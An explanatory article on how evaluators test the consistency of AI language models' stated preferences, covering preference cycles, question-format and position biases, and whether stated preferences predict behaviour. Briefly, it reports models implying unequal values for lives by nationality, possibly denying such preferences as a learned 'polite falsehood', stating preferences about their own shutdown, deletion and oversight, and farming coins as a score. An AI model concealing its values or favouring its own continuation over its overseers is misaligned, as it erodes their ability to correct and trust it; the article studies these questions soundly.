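# Rationality criteria for evaluating the stated preferences of AI systems

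## What evaluators judge when a system states a preference

Rationality criteria for stated preferences are tests of whether the choices an AI system reports are consistent with one another, along with rules for what to conclude when they aren't. Most of the tests come from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, and from experimental economics, where researchers have long run them on people. Since about 2023, researchers have also run them on large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models will answer almost any question about what they would prefer, but it is much less clear what the answers are evidence of.

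*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model helps to pick a target in a military operation. Striking any of three targets would serve the operation equally well, and the options differ only in their collateral harm. Striking target A makes civilians watch soldiers die, striking B damages an ally's tanks, and striking C destroys a religious site. Comparing the targets two at a time, the model answers that A is morally worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. Each answer may come with a respectable justification, but together they are no help in choosing a target, because the model has rated every target worse than another.

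A model's answers to a long series of questions about lives in different countries could be perfectly consistent and also imply that it would give up ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) derived roughly that rate from the choices of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

Most people will find the exchange rate far more disturbing than the cycle, but it breaks no rule of consistency. Someone could act on it for a lifetime without contradicting themselves. The cycle, however, can't guide a choice among the three targets, whatever the model's values are. An evaluator who calls both "irrational" has confused a fault in reasoning with a fault in values, and will probably choose the wrong fix.

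### Preferences, rankings and numbers

A stated preference is what a system says it would choose or prefer when asked. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the system's behaviour, much as economists since the 1930s have inferred shoppers' preferences from their purchases. The two can differ. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let them explore a virtual building of four rooms. One room held letters on the models' stated interests; the others held coding problems, repetitive chores and hostile criticism. Stated interests and behaviour correlated well in some models and conditions and less well in others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted one ranking per subject area to the stated choices of each of seven models. The rankings correctly predicted,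 on average, 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting, but the paper also reports a gap between the rankings and what the models did. Even when a system's answers are consistent, evaluators need a separate test of whether it acts on them.

Decision theorists write x ≻ y when an agent strictly prefers x to y, and x ∼ y when the agent is indifferent, meaning it considers them equally good. Completeness requires that for any two options x and y, x ≻ y, y ≻ x, or x ∼ y. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Stated fully, the rule must hold for "at least as good as", so that it covers indifference too. When preferences over a finite set of options obey both rules, a utility function can represent them by assigning each option a number U such that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. The term "utility" here does not imply utilitarian ethics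 or any claim about pleasure.

The three targets show how this works. Calling A worse than B amounts to preferring a strike on B to a strike on A. Suppose the model prefers C to B and B to A, and stops there. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 for C, B and A represent its ranking. So do 100, 7 and 0.5, since only the order counts. Now add the third answer, that A is preferable to C. The numbers would have to satisfy

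U(C) > U(B) > U(A) > U(C),

which makes U(C) larger than itself. No utility function exists, and so no process that simply ranked the targets by badness and picked the least bad could have produced all three answers. The exchange rate raises no such difficulty. Treat each quantity of lives in each country as an option, and ten American lives and one Japanese life just receive the same number.

### The forced-choice question

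The standard way to collect stated preferences is the forced-choice question. Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world, labelled Option A and Option B, and ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must reply with a single letter. The outcomes range from "You receive a kayak" to a ten per cent fall in global poverty. One-letter replies are easy to count and leave no prose to interpret, but a model with no preference still has to choose a letter.

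A language model asked to choose between options A and B may answer differently when asked again. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "A" has probability 0.7 and "B" has 0.3, asking ten times will return about seven As and three Bs, even though the model has not changed.

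Evaluators work with the probability that a model chooses each option. Mazeika and colleagues estimate these probabilities by asking each question twenty times, ten with the options in one order and ten in the other. Wasson and colleagues instead read the probabilities of the first token directly from the model, without repeating the question. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) interprets such token probabilities through a random utility model, in which each choice compares fixed scores plus random variation. The closer the scores of two options are, the closer their probabilities are to equal, and a model that is indifferent between them should give each label half the probability.

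That last inference holds only if the model doesn't favour the option listed first. A model that always picked the first option would choose x ten times and y ten times over the twenty askings, and its average would look like indifference. The evaluator has to check the results for each order separately to distinguish this from indifference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents every pair in both orders, in several wordings and with randomised names for the items.

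### Errors and ends

An end is something a system values for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. An error of reasoning is a pattern that fails by the standard of the system's own ends or beliefs. The distinction is old, and its most famous version is David Hume's view that reason does not choose our ends.

An evaluator can show that a system's preference is an error using only the system's other answers and beliefs, because the error is a conflict among them, but objecting to the system's ends requires an outside standard, such as the principle that nationality does not affect the worth of a life. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews builds a testing programme on the first kind of criticism. Andrews points out that a model's answers can be checked against the rules of rational choice without human labels, and that if they satisfy a full set of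 those rules, the same data cannot reveal any further failure by that standard. The model then behaves as if it had a definite set of beliefs and a definite utility function, though Andrews stresses that "both could be terrible".

The boundary is harder to place in a real case than these definitions suggest. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model whose choices imply unequal values for lives may deny this preference when asked directly. The denial may accurately describe the model's goal, in which case the choices depart from that goal and the unequal values are an error. Or the choices may reflect the goal, and the denial is a polite falsehood the model learned in training. The pairwise choices alone cannot settle this, because they are consistent with both explanations.

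### Four verdicts

An evaluator who finds a cycle or a surprising trade-off in a system's stated preferences can attribute it to the question, random variation, a reasoning error, or a goal the system has.

| Verdict | How it could explain the cycle over targets | How it could explain the ten-to-one rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The questions ran "A or B", "B or C", "C or A", and the model named the first option each time | The wording left open how the people die, and the model filled in a detail that changed its choice |
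| Random variation | The three targets seem almost equally bad to the model, and single answers scatter | The estimate rests on few or unstable answers, and a second round would give a very different figure |
| An error of reasoning | The model has a ranking of the harms and misapplies it in one comparison | The model holds that all lives count equally, and its choices fail to follow |
| An end | The model cares about something the labels omit, such as which target it spares, so the three questions do not offer the same three options | The model values a Japanese life more, for its own sake |

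Evaluators should first check whether the question or random variation fully explains a pattern, because if either does, the pattern is no evidence about the system's reasoning or values. Both explanations are realistic. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes that bear on the welfare of AI systems, including shutdown, in five question formats. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6 per cent depended on the format and only 12.4 per cent held up across formats. In data simulated with no format effect, the format-dependent share exceeded 36.5 per cent only one time in twenty. The estimate rests on five models, because the other three returned too few usable answers. It also concerns questions about the models' own situation, so it may not carry over to questions about money or foreign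 lives. Still, the effect is large enough that evaluators should be slow to draw conclusions about a model's values from a single format.

A question can also mislead evaluators if it doesn't specify a starting point. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a model that assumes cancer has already been cured. The model may assign little value to the news that cancer has been cured, which looks callous to an evaluator who doesn't know about that assumption.

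Random variation can easily produce cycles. Suppose a model ranks three options, but so weakly that each answer follows the ranking with probability 0.6, and an evaluator asks about each pair once. In one of the two possible cycles, two answers follow the ranking and one doesn't, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. In the other, one answer follows the ranking and two don't, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. About 24 per cent of such trials will therefore yield a cycle, even though the model has a ranking. If each answer follows the ranking with probability 0.9, the figure drops to 9 per cent.

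A pattern in stated preferences can have several causes at once. A model might value Japanese lives somewhat more than others, while an unlucky wording inflates the measured rate from two-to-one to ten-to-one. The evaluator then has to estimate how much each cause contributes, as Hung does, rather than attribute the whole pattern to one of them.

These problems also have different remedies. A bad question needs rewriting, and a question that gets noisy answers needs to be asked more times. For inconsistency, Andrews proposes penalizing violations of the rules during training so that the model learns to avoid them. That penalty would not change a coherent ten-to-one rate, because coherent choices don't violate the rules. To change the system's goals, someone has to decide which goals it ought to have.

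### Who relies on these judgements

Safety researchers want to know whether AI systems have goals, and which ones. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the danger a system poses depends on its propensities as well as its capabilities, and that developers should look for its values before it can act on them at scale. These researchers care most about coherent, objectionable goals, and the worst mistakes are to take an accident of wording for such a goal or to dismiss a real one as noise. There is little firm evidence to guide them so far. Hung contrasts the coherent preferences in *Utility Engineering* with a 2025 study by Mikaelson and colleagues, who found coherent preferences in only 10.4 per cent of the combinations of model and category they tested. The two studies used different models, outcomes and question formats, so nobody can say which difference explains the disagreement.

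Developers also use these methods to assess the welfare of their models. Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain whether its models have experiences or interests that matter morally, but wants to avoid violating their preferences if they have meaningful ones. For its *System Card* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos 5.1, the company had the model choose between pairs of tasks and used the choices to rate 3,640 tasks, much as chess federations rate players. It also offered the model trades between changes to its own circumstances, such as the ability to end conversations, and improvements in its helpfulness to users. The model chose the change to its circumstances in 25 per cent of trades. In most of those responses, however, it reasoned that the change would benefit users, and the figure fell to 13 per cent when those responses were excluded. About half of the model's apparent concern for its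 own welfare could therefore be a means to helping people, if one takes its stated reasons at face value. Anthropic says that it cannot yet separate welfare from the model's character, its tone and its awareness of being evaluated. The company published another welfare assessment with Mythos 5.2 in November, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in it.

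Anthropic has made commitments that depend on these measurements. Hung reports that it has promised to question each model before retiring it and to publish the answers, and that it has given some models the ability to end distressing conversations. If a model's answer came from the question format, acting on it does not help the model. In welfare policy, an unusual goal calls for the opposite of the treatment a safety researcher might want, because a strange but harmless preference may be exactly what the policy should respect.

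People who delegate decisions make up the largest group. Wasson and colleagues list criminal justice, hiring, law, medicine and national security as fields where people already use language models as decision aids. Cyclic preferences do direct damage in such work, apart from the classic worry that a trader could exploit them. Suppose a model compares job applicants in pairs and prefers Ana to Ben, Ben to Chloe, and Chloe to Ana. A recruiter has it compare two applicants, then compare the winner with the third. Chloe gets the job if the first pair is Ana and Ben, Ana gets it if the first pair is Ben and Chloe, and Ben gets it if the first pair is Chloe and Ana. The order of comparison determines who is hired, and a recruiter who sees only the final name would never know. Tests for cycles would not detect a consistent prejudice against applicants of one nationality, because a model with that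 prejudice would name the same winner in every order.

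## Collecting answers that reflect the system and not the question

A model that compares job applicants can pick whichever one comes first in the prompt, which is a simpler failure than preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Before judging any answers, an evaluator should therefore vary the features of the question that should not matter and check whether the answers change. The obvious ones are the order of the options, their labels, the wording, the form of the answer, the role or task that the prompt assigns, and whether the model reasons before it answers. Each produces a different pattern in the data when it distorts the result.

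### Order and labels

Averaging over both orders of the answer options can make a model that always gives the same letter look indifferent. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) tested how often this letter bias occurs by posing 18 value dilemmas to nine models, 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, while Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the order changed, choosing the same side 93 per cent of the time. Opus 4.8 gave mostly the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on all 18.

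Even if a model tossed a fair coin for every answer, the same letter would win in both orders on about a third of the dilemmas by chance. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same letter won in both orders on nine of 18 dilemmas, which Won and colleagues consider too close to chance to count as evidence of a letter bias. They recommend publishing the share of same-letter dilemmas alongside any average.

The first option is usually also labeled A, so the effect of labels needs to be tested separately from the effect of position. Suppose an evaluator asks three models with different response habits four versions of a question about options x and y.

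| Version of the question | Model that prefers x | Model that takes the first option | Model that answers "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is x, then B is y | A | A | A |
| A is y, then B is x | B | A | A |
| B is x, then A is y | B | B | A |
| B is y, then A is x | A | B | A |

The usual test covers only the top two rows, where the position habit and the letter habit produce identical answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews research on both habits, including a study in which 43 models favoured "A" even when the order was randomised. Researchers still dispute the direction of the bias but agree that it is large. An evaluator who always puts the option of interest in the same slot will add a fixed amount to each model's score. Because this amount differs from model to model, it could easily be mistaken for a difference in values.

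*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found position bias concentrated in choices between options that the model values nearly equally. There it works much like a tie-break, and an evaluator loses little by averaging it out. Position bias is more worrying between options that the model separates sharply in other questions, because it suggests that the model isn't using their content. Presentation order can also change whole rankings, as Wasson and colleagues found with moral rankings.

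### Reasoning, wording, role and answer format

Letting a model reason first can turn apparent neutrality into a firm choice. When Won and colleagues reached Opus 4.8 through a subscription client, it repeated its answer letter on 61 per cent of dilemmas. The figure fell to 39 per cent through the provider's programming interface, and to 22 per cent with reasoning also switched on. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it fell from 100 per cent to 22. The access route also matters. The researchers scored how lopsided each model's choices were, from 0 (always fifty-fifty) to 1 (always the same side). Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when they switched from the client to the programming interface, then stayed at about that level with reasoning. Evaluators therefore have to record how they accessed a model as well as its name. Won and colleagues claim that a repeated letter doesn't measure values at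 all, but they don't treat the answers given after reasoning as the model's true values.

A model's answers can be consistent across repeated runs and still depend on the prompt's wording. Tagliabue and Dung gave four models a 42-item questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, scored from 42 to 294, and ran it about 20 times in each condition. Claude Opus 4 averaged 177.7 on the plain version and 204.0 when the prompt also told it to put its reply inside a code block. The standard deviation was under five points in both conditions, so anyone who used only one version would have had a precise figure and no sign that a formatting instruction could change it by 26 points.

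Even an irrelevant role can change a model's answers to the same questionnaire. When Tagliabue and Dung told the models to assume a dislike of cats, which has nothing to do with the questions, the average rose by 18 points for Opus 4 and by 28 for Claude Sonnet 4. A relevant role, by contrast, should affect the answers. A model asked to play a miser should state a miser's preferences, and an evaluator would be wrong to record them as the model's own.

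Ordinary tasks can have similar effects. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and also with no task. Over 1.2 million choices, changing the task affected the answers far more than paraphrasing did. Exchange rates between outcomes, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. All five models also favoured the richer countries of the Global North more with no task than on average across the tasks. Most researchers ask their questions with no task, a condition that fell near one end of the range.

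Changing the answer format often changes the strength of a stated preference but not its direction. In *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, Robert Gambee took twelve tasks from an Anthropic system card, including writing a poem, planning the sabotage of nuclear power stations and doing nothing. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of these tasks, either in free text or in a fixed data format that forced a choice. Gambee converted the choices into ratings, with doing nothing set at zero. For both models, every other task's rating had the same sign in both formats. But the sizes of the ratings changed substantially, and for some tasks the error ranges in the two formats did not overlap. An evaluator could therefore report that Haiku 4.5 would rather write a poem than do nothing, but not how strong that preference is.

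Gambee also offered tasks two at a time. The rating of a pair roughly followed the sum of the ratings of its two tasks, except that Haiku 4.5 rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above pairs made from those same tasks. These ratings may still be consistent, since plenty of people want one slice of cake but would rather have none than three.

A forced choice also conceals how often a model would decline to rank the options. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values such as truthfulness and privacy. The models used those answers in 48 to 100 per cent of comparisons.

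### Five methods, the same outcomes

These experiments mostly vary one feature at a time. Hung instead compared whole elicitation methods, keeping the models and outcomes fixed. The 15 outcomes cover shutdown and deletion, freedom and oversight, pleasant and unpleasant work, and identity, including memory between conversations. Hung tested each of the eight models on every outcome five times under each of the five methods, collecting 11,400 scored answers in total.

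One method was a forced choice between two states of the world. In another, the model predicted a choice it was about to make. Two were ramps, in which the model tried to collect points while the penalty on one option rose. Its score was the penalty level at which it stopped taking the points. One ramp described the penalty in numbers and the other in words. In the fifth method, the model stated the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another.

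The headline figure of 87.6 per cent is the share of the variance in model-specific preferences that depended on the method. Differences between the models' rankings that changed with the method had a variance of 0.196, compared with 0.028 for differences that held under every method. A single method therefore measures differences between models poorly. The calculation leaves out preferences that all the models share, so the result does not mean that seven-eighths of everything a model states is an artefact. The shared ranking of outcomes had a variance of 0.188, nearly seven times that of the stable differences between models.

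Hung also reports a generalisability coefficient. Imagine repeating the experiment with five fresh methods of the same general sort. The coefficient estimates how much of the variation in a model's scores across the 15 outcomes would come back, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. It depends on the number of methods and the number of repeats:

G = stable ÷ (stable + method-dependent ÷ methods + noise ÷ (methods × repeats))

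Hung estimates the stable part at 0.028, the method-dependent part at 0.196 and noise at 0.328. With these estimates, the coefficient is 0.35 for five methods and five repeats, and 0.05 for one method used once. Repeats reduce only the noise term, so repeating a single method indefinitely would not raise the coefficient above about 0.12. Adding methods helps much more, but Hung calculates that it would take about 38 methods to reach 0.80, a conventional standard for decisions about individual cases.

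The coefficients behind the average varied widely between outcomes. The coefficient was 0.89 for whether a model would rather keep or lose human oversight, and 0.77 for its attitude to criticism. Four outcomes scored zero: deletion of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory between conversations. The models may still care about all four, but these five methods couldn't distinguish between models on them.

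The main finding is robust within the limits of the analysis. Removing any one method, any one model, or four outcomes that suited the verbal ramp poorly left the method-dependent share between 78 and 93 per cent. But the analysis excluded three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which was left out partly because it gave an exchange rate of exactly zero on every item that could be scored. Giving the same answer to every question is another sign that a method has failed, and it is easy to miss if the evaluator looks only at averages.

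The forced choice and the self-prediction ranked the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86. But the forced choice did not agree with either ramp, correlating at 0.01 with the numerical one and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung concedes that the negative correlation could come from a reversed scale, since the favourable wording on the verbal ramp was new, but the correlation near zero is harder to dismiss.

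One could reply that a ramp measures something different, namely how bad an outcome the model will accept in exchange for points. A model that cares a great deal about points will then look unafraid of shutdown. Both rankings could therefore be accurate, and faulty measurement would explain less of Hung's result than the headline suggests. The warning against trusting a single format applies either way.

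### When a new description should change the answer

Invariance is the rule that redescribing the options should not change the choice between them. Representing preferences with a utility function assumes invariance, because the function assigns numbers to outcomes, not to descriptions of them. If a model chooses x over y in one wording and y over x in another, U(x) would have to be both larger and smaller than U(y), unless the two wordings describe different outcomes.

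People break the rule readily. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Of those who read that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, compared with 22 per cent of those who read that 400 would die under it.

The standard objection is that rewording can change the situation. "Saves 200" is compatible with saving a few more, while "400 will die" sounds final, so readers who took the sentences that way were choosing between different programmes and did not contradict themselves. The objection is fair in this case, but it could be made about any rewording, and if every change of words creates a new option, no set of answers can violate invariance. There has to be some limit on which differences count. Since an error of reasoning is a failure by the system's own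 standards, the natural limit is to count only differences that the system itself would treat as a reason to choose differently.

An option's letter, its position in a list and whether it appears in a code block clearly should not affect which outcome a system prefers. If changing one of these flips the answer, invariance has failed, and the evaluator must work out whether the fault lies in the method or the system. If the model follows the content once it has room to reason, the one-letter format probably prevented it from producing a ranking it was capable of, and the evaluator should change the format. If the flips continue after reasoning, and the model's own answers classify letters as irrelevant, the model is making an error by its own standard. In both cases, a recruiter who uses the one-letter format to compare applicants can end up hiring the wrong person.

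Shopping gives examples that are harder to classify. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether small cues push models towards the premium version of a product. Describing the purchase as a special treat rather than a normal purchase raised the rate of premium choices by 248 per cent. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account raised it by 36 per cent. A treat is a different occasion, and a sensible shopper might spend more on one. Changing the source of the money is closer to redescribing the same choice, though not purely that, since many gift cards work in only one shop. An evaluator who counted both effects as breaches of invariance would overstate the models' irrationality, mostly because of the treat effect.

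Even deliberate paraphrases can change the question. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses several wordings to ask models to rate activities from 0 to 100. One wording is about how much the model would like the user to do the activity, and another is about how much the model would personally enjoy it. A model could consistently want someone to go for a run and have no view about enjoying one itself. If the ratings differ, the evaluator has to check whether the wordings mean the same thing before attributing the difference to noise or confusion.

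The same objection applies to the writing tasks that Trhlik and colleagues used. A model choosing the "cooler" country for a Reddit post may be serving Reddit's readers, in which case the task changes the model's means but not its ends. But the researchers also asked which country has the higher life expectancy and which is more democratic, and those answers shouldn't depend on where the text will appear. For each model and question, they compared the country rankings from every pair of tasks. The rankings differed significantly in 40 per cent of comparisons on subjective questions and 31 per cent on the two factual ones. The factual shifts were small. The gap in average rank between the Global North and South moved by 0.4 places, compared with 1.9 on subjective questions. So adapting to the audience may account for much of the effect of context, but some of it looks like inconsistency.

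### Whether the answers predict anything

Answers that stay the same through all these changes could still reflect only a settled way of answering questions. To check, researchers compare the answers with what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences.

The measured match between a model's stated preferences and its choices also depends on which answers the evaluator allows. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values by each model's stated preferences, then by its choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when every answer was a forced choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because weak preferences dropped out. When models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to nearly zero or below for many of them, because few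 firm choices were left to rank.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a broader test, reported in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked five leading models, unnamed in the paper, to compare 72 entities that might receive donations. Rankings from pairwise choices correlated at 0.91 or higher with rankings that the models wrote out directly. To check that the models could rank things on request, the researchers also asked them to sort the names alphabetically, and the models did so almost perfectly.

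All five models gave advice in line with their preferences. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the ranking implied by each model's advice correlated with its own preference ranking at between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to advise on entities they ranked low. These are strong results, but the advice question closely resembles the preference question. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to rely on their own preferences.

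Slama and colleagues found no consistent link between the models' preferences and their effort. They told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn a donation for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred. One of these answered 88.9 per cent of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5 per cent for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers in 9,427. One model showed the opposite pattern and two showed none. On longer tasks that required web searches, programming or breaking into practice computer systems, preferences made no detectable difference, but the researchers warn that they ran too few trials to detect a small effect.

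*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a more demanding experiment. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from a terminal illness. The researchers used rankings fitted to each model's choices to produce 8,400 pairs of texts, with one text in each pair written for a high-ranked outcome and the other for a low-ranked one. A panel of three other models judged the pairs without seeing the outcomes. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

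Other versions of the experiment suggest that the models could have written better and that the judges could tell good work from bad. When the prompt urged the model to try harder, its text won 76.8 per cent of the time. When the prompt called it a "world-class" writer or translator instead of a "skilled" one, it won 61.2 per cent of the time. When success would fund something plainly harmful, its text won only 40.5 per cent of the time against one written with no outcome attached. The models evidently responded to what the sponsor would fund, but they didn't write better for outcomes they claimed to prefer.

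This doesn't rule out that preferences sometimes affect effort. The seven models did not include the strongest available, and the quality of a short text is a narrow measure. *Value Leakage* reports that models' persistence in a multi-step task did depend on who would receive the resulting donation. Persistence may therefore be a better measure of motivation than writing quality.

A model's answers to questions can also imply different preferences from its moves in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models give to a partner's payoff and to the environment, first from standard one-off questions and then from their moves in strategic games. Both weights were higher when estimated from the questions. Every model's weight on the environment was high in the questions and much lower in the games.

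The four-room experiment by Tagliabue and Dung tested whether models would give up coins to follow their stated preferences. Each model had ten sessions of 10 or 20 minutes under each of three sets of rules. In the first, it explored freely. In the second, entering the room that matched its stated interests cost 20 coins, while entering the room full of hostile criticism cost two. In the third, entering the hostile room earned 20 coins and entering the favoured room earned two. The table gives the average share of letters that each model read in its favoured room. A model with no favourite would read about 25 per cent of its letters in any one room.

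| Model | Free exploration | Favoured room costs more | Hostile room pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4 kept its favourite under pressure, while Sonnet 4 mostly gave up its own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely had a favourite. Once entering the hostile room earned coins, it went in and out repeatedly, collecting an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes.

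A drop in the favoured room's share can be rational, because anyone with consistent preferences buys less of something when its price rises. It is hard to explain why the coins mattered to the models. Nobody had told them what the coins were for, and in the paying condition there was nothing to spend them on. The models may have treated the coins as a score, because training rewards high scores. They were also poor at the arithmetic. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left, so some of its apparent thrift was a mistake about its budget.

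In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested models' preferences without asking about them. They added a pattern associated with good or bad feelings to a model's internal activity while it processed passages about one of two meaningless "zones", switched the pattern off, and let the model choose a zone. In five of seven models, the choice followed the hidden pattern even when every visible word was the same. In a further test, one model regularly used a tool to remove a negative pattern but did not seek out a positive one. This resembles the writing competition, where harmful outcomes made the work worse but preferred outcomes did not improve it. Two experiments on different models are weak evidence, but researchers looking for preferences that guide behaviour might start with what models avoid.

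### Stated preferences that guide no behaviour

A ranking can be stable and sincere without motivating whoever made it. A dog show judge, for example, may rank the dogs consistently and not care which one wins. If a model's answers are like that, they record its judgments about which outcomes are better, and the evaluator has no grounds for calling them goals.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* concludes that an unequal exchange rate between nationalities, derived from forced choices, is weak evidence that a model would work to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. This seems right for the models and tasks the paper covers, and it gives safety researchers less reason for alarm. However, safety researchers worry most about a stronger model working for days on a task with many opportunities to steer the result, and the finding provides little reassurance about that situation.

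A model's stated preferences affect people who take its advice, even if the model never acts on those preferences itself. If a user asks which of two charities to support and follows the model's recommendation, the model's ranking determines where the money goes, whether or not the model wants to help that charity. Likewise, the cycle in the model's rankings of job applicants misleads a recruiter who relies on them.

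Welfare policy should rely more on the behavioural tests. If a preference makes no difference to what a model does, the only reason to spend resources on satisfying it is what the model says, which a formatting instruction may be enough to change. The case for satisfying Opus 4's preference for its favourite room is stronger, because the preference appeared both in what the model said and in where it went, and it persisted when the room cost ten times as much.

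## Telling a real preference cycle from noise

Even when questions are well worded, a model's answers can form a cycle by chance. If a model chooses at random between the options in each of the three pairs in a triad (a set of three options), there are eight equally likely patterns of answers, and two are cycles. About a quarter of triads will therefore look cyclic. Seven options contain 35 triads, so a model with no preferences will produce about nine cyclic triads on average.

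Repeating the question and taking the majority answer helps less than one might expect. Suppose a model's true rate of choosing A over B is 55 per cent. In a sample of 20 answers, B gets the majority about a quarter of the time, and another 16 per cent of samples are tied. With 100 answers, B still gets the majority 13 per cent of the time. Reducing the risk of a wrong majority to 5 per cent takes about 270 answers, compared with about 65 if the true rate is 60 per cent and 15 if it is 70 per cent.

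### Why the number of cycles is a poor measure

Many researchers count cycles and treat the total as a score for irrationality. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show that this score can be badly misleading. Suppose someone prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, except in one pair, so that changing one answer would give a perfect ranking. If they prefer 0 to 2, there is one cycle (2 over 1, 1 over 0, 0 over 2). If the exception is instead that they prefer 0 to 101, there are 100 such cycles, one for each number in between.

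The number of cycles also depends on which options the evaluator picks, and it will be higher when the options are close in value. A list that ranges from a kayak to a fall in global poverty will yield few cycles because most pairs have a clear favorite, which may partly explain the low cycle rate reported in *Utility Engineering*. To interpret a count, an evaluator needs to know how many cycles chance would produce for that model and those options.

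### Noise around a single ranking

Random utility models supply that benchmark. With θ for an option's fixed score and ε for the fresh noise that each choice adds to it, the model picks i over j when

θᵢ + εᵢ > θⱼ + εⱼ.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this in 1927, with noise that follows a normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, uses a slightly different noise distribution that gives a simple formula:

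P(i over j) = e^θᵢ ÷ (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing A over C are the odds of choosing A over B multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C. If an AI system chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time (odds of 7 to 3) and B over C 60 per cent of the time (3 to 2), it should choose A over C 78 per cent of the time (7 to 2). Thurstone's model also gives 78 per cent.

An evaluator need not commit to either formula, because they share consequences that can be tested directly. Write P(AB) for the probability of choosing A over B, and suppose that P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least ½. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires

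P(AC) ≥ ½,

so that the majority choices form a ranking. Strong stochastic transitivity requires

P(AC) ≥ the larger of P(AB) and P(BC).

Under the strong rule, the choice between A and C should be at least as lopsided as the choice between A and B or between B and C, because the gap from A to C includes both smaller gaps. Every random utility model satisfies this rule if the noise is equally large for every option.

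A model might also have several rankings and use a different one each time it answers. Its majority choices can then form a cycle even if every ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in 1785. If three voters rank three candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example with one person. A professor always meets a student at the nearest of three places, but teaches in a different building each day. Over a term, the professor's majority choices form a cycle, although each choice minimised walking.

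There is a limit to what a mix of rankings can produce. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". However often the model switches between rankings, it follows that

P(AB) + P(BC) + P(CA) ≤ 2.

If each choice follows a ranking drawn at random from a fixed mix, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A can add up to at most 2. Condorcet's three voters, who rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, reach exactly 2, because two of the three voters make each of those choices. For up to five options, a mix of rankings can explain the pairwise choice probabilities if every set of three options stays within this limit in both directions around the cycle. With six or more options, further conditions are needed.

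The table applies the three standards to the example above, where P(AB) is 70 per cent and P(BC) is 60 per cent.

| How often the model chooses A over C | One ranking with equal noise? | Do the majorities form a ranking? | Could a mix of rankings produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | No | No | Yes |
| 20% | No | No | No |

At 60 per cent, the model violates strong transitivity without any cycle, so such a violation is not necessarily evidence of a cycle. At 40 per cent there is a majority cycle, but Condorcet's explanation could still account for it. That explanation fails only at 20 per cent, where 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.1, which is above the limit of 2.

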